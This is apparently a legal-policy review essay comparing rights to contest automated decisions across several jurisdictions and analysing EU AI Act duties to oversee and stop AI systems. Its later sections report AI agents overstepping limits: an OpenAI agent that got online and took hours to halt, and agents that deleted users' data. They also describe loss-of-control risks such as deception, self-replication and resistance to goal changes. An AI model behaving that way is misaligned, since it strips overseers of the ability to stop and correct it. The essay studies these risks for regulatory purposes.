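The Brazilian rule still requires a business to provide clear information about its criteria and procedures. If the business withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. The European Commission infers that a business cannot refuse to deal with a request on grounds of secrecy. That may be too generous, because the law says only that the authority *may* audit, and an audit for discrimination wouldn't necessarily tell the borrower why the bank refused the loan. Maranhão, of the University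 of São Paulo, and a co-author argue that Brazil's approach to automated decisions is distinct from Europe's, and trace the differences to the wording its legislators chose.

### What the borrower gets

In China, a borrower can refuse to let the lender decide "only through automated decision making", and Article 24 contains no exception for contracts or consent. On paper this is the strongest of the six rights, but it is less clear what the lender must do after a refusal. Having a loan officer decide would comply, but the article doesn't require the lender to employ one, and an online lender might reply that it offers only automated loans. Article 16 stops businesses from denying service to people who withhold consent to unnecessary data processing. Whether it also protects someone who accepts the processing and objects only to the automation is harder to say. China has since issued a national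 standard on such decisions, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), which took effect in October 2025 but is only recommended.

Nigeria and Kenya provide human review in roughly the European sense. Quebec and South Africa give the person a chance to comment, as Convention 108+ does. Quebec comes close to human review, because the comments must go to an employee "in a position to review the decision", but section 12.1 doesn't expressly oblige that employee to reconsider the decision. In practice, Brazil's rule gives people a right to an explanation, plus a second automated assessment.

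Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant missed three payments last year. The applicant was in hospital at the time and has since paid everything. The data are accurate, so a right to correct errors does not help.

In Nigeria, the applicant can insist that someone at the bank step in, and can explain about the hospital. That person can consider the explanation even if the software has no field for it. The bank may still refuse the loan, but the explanation could change the result.

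In Brazil, the bank can respond to the same request by running the file through a program again. If this second program uses the same data and similar rules, it will almost certainly produce the same refusal. The applicant may learn that missed payments count heavily, and might then apply elsewhere or wait until the record improves. A second program could do better if it used different data or could read the applicant's letter, as current language models can, but the law leaves that choice to the bank.

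If the software had instead confused the applicant with somebody of the same name, the two outcomes would probably be the same. Brazilian law lets people correct inaccurate data, and running the software again on the corrected file should then give the right answer. Human review is most useful when the data are accurate but leave out relevant facts about the person.

These differences make it hard to say that the world is adopting a single right. Shany argues that a right to a human decision-maker is well on its way to becoming a universal human right, while acknowledging that its content is still changing. The number of countries with some provision supports the first point. But of the six statutes here, only Kenya's and Nigeria's plainly let a person obtain a decision involving a human, and both closely copy European texts.

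### Countries that left the right out or loosened it

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no right to contest an automated decision. People can obtain, correct and erase their data and file grievances, and a business likely to use data for a decision about someone must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. In 2018 the expert committee behind the first draft, chaired by the former judge B. N. Srikrishna, discussed the European right but preferred to make businesses weed out discrimination through their own processes and audits. It chose a duty on operators over a right to contest, although the act that Parliament passed contains little of that duty either. The refused borrower with the hospital bills would have to rely on the bank's goodwill or on banking rules.

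Japan has no general right of this kind either, and its adequacy decision suggests that it has paid little for the omission.

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, businesses can make significant automated decisions on almost any lawful ground. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Businesses must still inform people about significant automated decisions, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The refused borrower can therefore still get a human review but can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, which should make it harder for businesses to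 avoid these rules by adding a token reviewer.

The European Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK in December 2025, after the UK Parliament had passed the change. The Commission had little standing to object, because its own Digital Omnibus proposal would move Article 22 in a similar direction.

### California and Colorado

The idea reached the United States through state consumer law. Several states, starting with Virginia and Colorado in 2021, let consumers opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the GDPR. California and Colorado have since gone further.

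California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Such decisions include hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses must give notice before they use the technology, explain on request how it reached its output and what role the output played in the decision, and let consumers opt out.

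California lets a business avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The business can therefore choose between two of the variants found abroad, a right of refusal and a right to human review. Most will presumably prefer the appeal, because they can keep automating every decision and need human reviewers only for the ones that people challenge. For some hiring, work allocation and university admission decisions, they do not have to offer either if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

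California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved if they can interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This resembles the European test for a meaningful reviewer, but California includes it in the rule itself. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision. Because that provision was dropped, an employer falls outside the rules if a manager genuinely considers each software recommendation.

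California's rules may protect refused borrowers less than the list of covered decisions implies, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must still give refused applicants the main reasons, or explain how to get those reasons, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Americans have had this right since the 1970s, but it doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed.

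Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have created a right to contest AI decisions. After an adverse decision in fields such as lending or employment, the deployer would have had to give reasons, let the consumer correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". The Act would have gone further than Article 22 by also covering decisions in which an AI system was a substantial factor but a human had the final say.

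The appeal provision never took effect in that form. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps data correction and human reconsideration of adverse outcomes, but requires reconsideration only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. That limit could matter a good deal, because human review is nearly always technically feasible, whereas a lender can plausibly argue that reviewing a refused $300 loan costs more than the loan would earn.

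### Enforcement outside Europe

Brazil's courts have begun to apply Article 20. In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice ruled on the case of a driver whom the ride-hailing company 99 had removed from its platform. It accepted that drivers can seek a review of automated decisions about their profiles, and held that a platform may suspend a driver immediately for a serious breach but must let the driver present a defence afterwards. Compared with the Amsterdam judgments on Uber, the ruling puts less weight on whether a human took part in the original decision and more on whether the driver got a hearing.

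Detailed rules have taken longer. A technical note from Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD (2025), summarizes responses to a public consultation on regulating Article 20, part of a project on the authority's agenda for 2025 and 2026. Such rules could settle what a "review" must involve. According to the European Commission, a breach of individuals' rights is never a light infringement under the authority's penalty rules, so a business that ignored requests for review would risk a substantial fine.

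Mondaq's *Proposed amendments to Québec privacy law* reports that Quebec's reform bill, as introduced, also allowed administrative penalties for breaches of the automated decision rule, among other grounds. The maximum was C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

Kenya's data commissioner has acted against digital lenders, whose apps often approve or refuse small loans automatically. In September 2023 the commissioner fined the lender Mulla Pride nearly 3 million shillings over a complaint that it had used contact details obtained from third parties to send people threatening messages and calls about debts. The complaint did not concern how the lender's software decided who could borrow.

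## What must an operator do under a duty to monitor, intervene and stop?

An operator's duty to control a system applies even if nobody complains, unlike a person's right to contest a decision. The EU's AI Act splits this duty between the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. If a bank buys loan-scoring software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint those people, monitor the system and, in some circumstances, suspend its use.

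Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed both in July 2026. Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply, but they have much less to do with stopping a system.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, includes the 2026 amendments and lists what the system must enable its overseers to do.

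They must understand what the system can and can't do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. At the bank, this might mean knowing that the software is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and noticing if refusals double in a week. A loan officer who sees one file at a time would probably miss the rise in refusals, so the vendor may have to supply overall figures as well as individual scores.

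The system must also be supplied in a way that lets overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. This is an odd requirement for a product designer, because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. The vendor can put a warning in the manual, or design the screen so that the officer records an opinion before seeing the score, but it can't make the officer sceptical. The provision doesn't require overseers to resist the bias successfully.

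The next item on the list is interpreting the output correctly. A score of 540 is little use to an officer who doesn't know whether it predicts a missed payment or a complete default, or how often it is wrong. The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't specify any.

The overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Here the operator's duty comes closest to the right to contest. Without waiting for a complaint, a loan officer who can override the system could approve the loan for the applicant who missed three payments while in hospital. A reviewer under Article 22 of the GDPR would need the same power, but Article 14 does not entitle the applicant to have anyone use it.

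According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, having a person present isn't enough. The paper finds the same approach in the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, under which a business can't take a system out of that category by adding a person who can't overturn the result.

Finally, the overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state is easy to define for loan software, because applications can wait in a queue until a loan officer gets to them. It is harder to define for an agent that has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another, because stopping immediately could be worse than letting the transfer finish. The provider therefore has to work out in advance what stopping should involve.

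The article requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A vendor could reasonably argue that software for sorting loan applications doesn't need the emergency stop of an industrial robot. This qualification makes the article workable across very different products, but it makes a breach harder to prove.

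Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, is the only kind of system with a fixed procedure. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

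### Who builds the stop function and who uses it

The provider must supply a system that the deployer's staff can stop, though it can leave the staffing to the deployer. Under Article 14, it can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the vendor might build a control that halts automatic refusals and tell the bank to keep a trained employee on duty to operate it.

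The deployer is responsible for using the control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most here, since Perez often found it missing where a stop was otherwise possible. An employee who has to ask three managers before pausing the software has little authority in practice. A regulator may struggle to detect this from outside, since appointment letters and training records show who is supposed to be in charge but not whether that person could overrule the software.

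The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, and it "shall suspend the use of that system". This duty to stop applies even if no one has been harmed yet and the deployer isn't certain that there is a risk.

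If the bank's staff noticed that the software had begun refusing almost every applicant over 60, whatever their income, the bank would have reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights. It would have to stop using the software and report the problem, even if no applicant had complained and the vendor insisted that the model was working as designed.

Deployers must inform "without undue delay", but the duty to suspend has no deadline of its own. A court would probably expect suspension to be at least as prompt, since it would be strange if a bank could report a danger on Monday and keep the software running until Friday. Article 26 separately requires deployers to report a serious incident immediately and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The logs should help investigators establish when the staff knew enough to act.

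A financial institution, such as a bank, is taken to meet the monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. This exception refers to monitoring but not suspension, so a bank would presumably still have to stop using a dangerous system.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that providers must design oversight measures and explain them to deployers, but that deployers aren't clearly obliged to implement them. That seems slightly too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and it preserves their freedom to organize their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if implementation is optional. Still, they are right that the text doesn't spell the obligation out, and a deployer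 that wanted to spend as little as possible on oversight could argue that it has no such obligation. The quality of the monitoring also depends on the instructions. If the vendor's manual never mentions checking refusals by age, the bank can follow it and still miss the problem.

### When these duties start to apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring or recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

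The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising companies and assessing their products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in early 2026 the draft standard covering human oversight had not yet reached public consultation. Without the delay, providers would have had to design stop functions without that standard. But the delay also means that, for at least another year, deployers have no statutory duty under Article 26 to suspend a dangerous system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* suggests that in the meantime contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does.

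The idea behind these duties is older than the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act's pre-market checks as modelled on EU product safety legislation. The 2026 amendments rely on older law even more, because they let the Commission limit a requirement of the Act for a product if existing safety rules already protect people as well as that requirement would. The exception for banks rests on similar reasoning, since financial regulation already contained rules on internal governance and control. Outside the EU, South Korea's AI statute also places oversight duties on operators, and some US states regulate the developers of frontier models.

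### How the EU treats general-purpose models

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the law treats a high-risk product and the general-purpose model it uses as two separate objects. If a software company builds and sells a recruitment tool based on another company's language model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and must comply with Article 14. The model's developer has its own duties under a different chapter of the Act, whether or not anyone uses the model for recruitment.

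The strictest of these duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. This is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely as other businesses build on the model. A model falls into this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, or if the Commission designates it. The threshold in US state laws is 10^26.

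artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers of such models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025. None of them mentions a stop button, an overseer or a duty to halt. One could argue that Article 55 requires a provider to switch a model off when a risk is so serious that nothing else would mitigate it, but a court would have to infer this from the word "mitigate".

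The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with Article 55. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs call it a voluntary tool. Until an official standard exists, a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers even a model that behaves perfectly well, if nobody can reliably shut it down, so it is broader than the usual picture of a model acting against its makers' wishes. Possible sources of loss of control include deception, self-replication,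 resistance to changes in the model's goals, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems without human direction.

A signatory has to turn this definition into limits it can measure. It does this in its *frontier framework*, a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. There it sets out tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. One tier for loss of control might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. The company then tests the model, adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, and determines whether the risk is acceptable.

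If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory may not proceed. It must take measures to reduce the risk and then reassess it, and where necessary it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. The same applies if the company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The commitment covers development, sale and use, including the company's own use of the model. On paper, a company that found it could no longer reliably shut down a model would have to stop developing it, even if no customer had ever had access.

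The Code's weakness is that it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must normally arrange testing by independent evaluators. But the Code doesn't fix the point at which the risk of losing control becomes too high, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about similar models and both comply. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Code contains little on controlling agents and doesn't cover emergency stops at the level of the model. It mentions incident monitoring tools for agents and defences against models that undermine their own safeguards, but only as examples of what a company might do.

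### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can respond before the Commission imposes the fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

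The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Its question-and-answer page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which these aren't enough. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may also open a structured dialogue, during which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

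This procedure is much better suited to a dispute over whether a company should sell a model than to an emergency that develops over a few hours. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model also concerns its availability to others. A company might take a model off the European market but keep running it in its own data centre, so withdrawal would do little if the model had escaped control there.

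### Whether any of this is a duty to halt

The provisions differ in whether they require the ability to stop, require an actual stop, or let a regulator ask for one.

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Is it a duty to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | People must be able to stop the system safely | No, only a shutdown capability |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend use if there is reason to think it may create a risk | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
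| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Assess and mitigate the risk | Not expressly |
| Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | A voluntary commitment, using the company's own criteria |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Provider that receives a request from the Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Only on request, and only as to its availability on the market |

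The September incident at OpenAI, in which staff took about two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got online, shows how much these rules leave open. Even if Article 26 had been in force, it wouldn't have applied, because an information-search test isn't one of the listed high-risk uses. Article 55 would have required OpenAI to mitigate systemic risks from a model covered by that article, but it sets no time limit for ending a run. If the model wasn't yet on the market, it might not have counted as a general-purpose model, since the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which expressly covers risks arising from development.

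A company following the Code would have had stronger reasons to act, because the Code covers development and treats the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk. But its rule on proceeding concerns whether the model as a whole is acceptable, and sets no time limit for an employee to stop a misbehaving agent. The EU's clearest duty to halt therefore applies to the bank with faulty loan software, while the developer of a much more capable model has a looser obligation.

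### The objection from speed and opacity

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the abilities listed in Article 14 are useful only if a person can follow what the system is doing in real time and it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. They argue that Article 14 depends on this assumption and that it fails for AI agents, which may act far faster than a person can read and may pass parts of the job to other agents. People also have only a limited understanding of how these systems reach their decisions.

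They illustrate the wider problem with an experiment in which Anthropic asked its Claude model to run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month it had lost money. A later version with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO" did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

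The sums were trivial, but to know when to press stop, an overseer in this case would have needed to watch the running total more than the individual actions. Giving one customer a discount is ordinary business. The losses came from a pattern that only became obvious after many such decisions, so someone approving or checking them individually might have let nearly all of them through.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt two familiar safeguards. Someone must specify in advance what will trigger a kill switch, which is difficult if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, needs a safe state to return to, and some actions can't be undone. The objection about triggers applies more to automatic switches than to manual ones. At OpenAI the automatic stop failed but the manual stop worked, and nobody had to understand the agent's reasoning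 to use it. But a manual stop takes effect only when someone uses it, and an agent can do a great deal in two and a half hours.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* offers the fullest reply. It accepts that the Act has no separate category for agents but argues that the Act's rules cover them, because its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy". Much of the paper's advice on compliance is to impose limits before the agent starts work. The provider should list every external action the agent can take, the systems and data it can reach, and the people it might affect. The provider should then restrict the agent's permissions through controls outside the language model, so that the model can't bypass them.

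If an email agent has no permission to delete messages, nobody has to notice a deletion in time to prevent it. Limiting permissions this way resembles the preset thresholds for emergency braking in Baum and Laux's example.

Permissions can't prevent every mistake. An agent that tidies an inbox must be able to delete some messages, and no permission setting can identify the ones the user would miss. The vending machine agent was allowed to set prices, and it lost money by setting them badly. The provider could require confirmation above a certain amount, or have another program watch the totals and alert a person, but either would make the agent less independent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight is costly and removes some of the reason for using an agent. That is a fair warning about the burden of compliance, but it also suggests that businesses won't provide enough oversight voluntarily,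 which is an argument for a duty.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* supports a stricter version of the reply. It concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways its provider can't trace. On this view, Article 14 makes effective oversight a condition of selling a high-risk agent, rather than assuming that people can oversee every agent, so one that nobody can oversee should stay off the market. This is a good answer in principle, but in practice it depends on regulators being willing to refuse a product that businesses want. The AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026.

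A company may also be unable to tell whether its agent meets the condition. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a business building an agent on someone else's model needs detailed information about how that model behaves, but the Act's disclosure rules don't require the model's developer to provide enough of it. The recruitment company in the earlier example could be responsible for explaining failures whose causes only its supplier can investigate.

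The harder reply also doesn't help with agents that aren't high-risk. The classification mostly depends on what a system is for, so an agent that screens job applicants falls under Article 14 and one that writes software generally doesn't, even if it can delete a company's data. Neither Summer Yue's inbox agent nor the coding agent that deleted data while Jeremy Crane was watching it would ordinarily have fallen under Article 14. The Act doesn't require a stop button for agents like these unless they are put to a high-risk use.

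## Which conception protects people better, and do human checks work?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a right to contest or a duty on operators protects people better, and much of the disagreement is about who is likely to notice a mistake. Both approaches also assume that a human who looks at a machine's mistake will recognize it, but the results of research testing that assumption are not very encouraging.

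### The case for individual rights

Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. No one discovered the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells the case from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

A right to contest suits people like Taylor, who know something about themselves that the software has wrong or doesn't have. The loan applicant who missed three payments while in hospital is in the same position. The bank could study its refusal rates and never learn about the hospital stay, so the applicant is the easiest source of that fact and perhaps the only one.

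There are reasons to give people rights besides catching errors. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) sorts worries about automated decisions into three groups. Instrumental worries concern bad results, such as error and bias. Dignitary worries concern a person's dignity and autonomy, which a business may fail to respect even when it reaches the right answer. Justificatory worries concern whether the reasoning is legitimate. For example, a bank that refuses people loans because of their address may predict defaults quite well and still owe them a better reason.

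Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address dignity and justification. But rights alone do too little about error and bias across a whole system, so Kaminski would combine them with regulation that public authorities and companies develop together.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a right to contest AI decisions in the United States, where recent proposals had concentrated on regulating systems in advance. They say it would fit the country's long tradition of due process, the principle that people are owed a fair procedure when an authority decides against them. They also consider how legislators could design the right. Legislators can specify details such as notices and deadlines, or set a general standard for others to interpret. They can concentrate on procedure, or give people substantive grounds on which to win. Article 22 of the GDPR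 leaves most of this open, whereas the US procedure for disputing a credit card charge is much more specific. The design matters to the refused borrower, because a bare right to "contest" leaves it largely unclear what the bank must do with the complaint.

### Huq's objection, and what it leaves standing

Huq examines the usual reasons for a right to a human decision and finds none of them sufficient. One is accuracy, to which Huq objects that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Huq cites research on domestic violence cases suggesting that replacing judges' decisions with a machine's could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. US constitutional law also treats accuracy as a property of the whole process and doesn't guarantee any individual a correct result.

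Huq is also unpersuaded by the argument from dignity. A welfare applicant may have to describe personal failings to a powerful stranger, who judges them hurriedly and may dislike the applicant. Some people find software easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Criminal defendants take part in their trials mostly through lawyers, which suggests to Huq that the law doesn't value personal involvement for its own sake.

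Huq would therefore consider a different right, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards. Huq limits this proposal to decisions suitable for machines, which excludes those with an ethical component and those without enough historical data.

But a system's overall accuracy doesn't help Taylor if it gets her case wrong. She needed someone to correct her record. Huq considers people's interest in giving reasons and remains sceptical, but this interest still seems the best ground for a right of some kind. It supports a right to be *heard* more than a right to a human decision, because a second program that took the applicant's letter about the hospital into account might satisfy most of it. Kaminski and Urban defend a right to contest, while Huq attacks a right to a human decision, so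 they disagree less than it first appears.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) examines the same motives, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". The paper proposes replacing it with a wider set of legal mechanisms for fostering human agency, because humans in the loop are no longer enough on their own.

### Lobel's argument for automation

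Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than Huq and argues that the law should sometimes require a machine. People would have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and operators would have a duty to use it. Lobel finds it perverse that legislators insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, since that is when mistakes do the most harm. Lobel also argues that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the people now doing the job, on performance, scale, opacity, the ease of tracing failures, the prospects for improvement and legal liability.

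Lobel's best example is aviation. International rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. Pilots therefore have to let the autopilot fly in conditions where a small error could be fatal.

That example works because everyone agrees on the goal and can measure whether the aircraft achieved it, which is often not true of decisions about people. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond to arguments of this kind. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that evidence of deep human flaws doesn't show that machines would do better. This reply is strong for a custody dispute, where people disagree about what a good outcome is, but weaker for predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

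Some of Lobel's other evidence doesn't support removing the human either. One study Lobel cites found that algorithmic tools improved child welfare caseworkers' work, but those tools assisted the caseworkers rather than replacing them. Lobel also says that criminal justice tools such as COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, reduce racial bias overall. But Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, cites the news organization ProPublica's finding that COMPAS systematically gave racialized defendants higher risk scores than white defendants.

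### The case for duties on operators

A right to contest protects only those who use it, and they are unlikely to be representative of the people a system has wronged. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues this using the example of families who receive a disappointing exam prediction. Only some have the money and confidence to appeal, and some may appeal even when the prediction is right. If better-off families get errors corrected more often, the remaining errors fall more heavily on poorer ones. For these reasons, the essay argues that mandatory audits are better than individual lawsuits.

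Some harms are also invisible to the people who suffer them. Suppose a lender's software charges everyone in one district slightly more interest than their records justify. Each borrower loses a little and sees only their own rate, so none has much reason to complain. An operator could quickly find the pattern by comparing districts. Viljoen (2021) argues more broadly that the harm in collecting data about people lies partly in the social inequality it can produce or amplify. On that view, the right remedy is more democratic control over how organizations use data, rather than individual rights over it.

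An explanation does not always help either. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information about the software gives people the illusion of a remedy. The borrowers in the district might receive clear explanations of their own rates and still not know about everyone else's.

One weakness of placing duties on operators is that somebody has to check the operator. When a bank wrongly refuses a borrower, it loses one customer's interest payments and may never find out that the customer would have repaid the loan. It therefore has less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for bad loans. Kaminski argues that systemic regulation will fail without some accountability to the public and to the people affected, and that individual rights can provide part of that accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that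 humans "over the loop", who monitor from a distance, are also slow to notice harm to individuals.

Advocates of group rights try to combine the two approaches. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Borrowers in the overcharged district could then challenge the software itself, without each proving a separate error. This would reduce inequality between appellants, although someone would still need enough data to spot the pattern.

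### Do people catch a machine's errors?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, while others rely on officials' discretion or require their input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are generally bad at the oversight these policies expect and, worse, that such a policy can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and help the agency avoid responsibility for it.

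Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. It seems right to make agencies prove that oversight works rather than assume it, but Green designed the proposal for governments, and a private bank has no equivalent public process.

Lawmakers still seem to rely on human oversight despite research on its limits. Koulu complained in 2020 that EU policy documents ignored earlier research on the limits of human control. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

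The experiments show people erring in both directions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than a control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

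Real judges also depart from algorithms. In one experiment covered by the review, judges who saw a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because a judge who agrees after careful thought counts the same as one who agrees without thinking. The review's best evidence for keeping a human involved is research in which a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information the algorithm lacked.

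But discretion can also introduce errors. The review describes work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Being black was associated with longer sentences, so some of these departures may have reflected the judges' own bias.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If this holds generally, human monitoring is least useful when the algorithm makes its largest errors.

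*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, brings together much of this evidence. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, so a *g* of 0.5 means half a standard deviation better.

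Humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (−0.27), as most decisions about loans or benefits do.

Two of the underlying experiments show how this happens. People had to spot fake hotel reviews in one and classify pictures of birds in the other, with the same AI accuracy and interface in both.

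| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. Across all the experiments, combining humans and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better performer when humans were better alone, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. This is a problem for the law because a bank is most likely to automate lending if its software already outperforms its loan officers.

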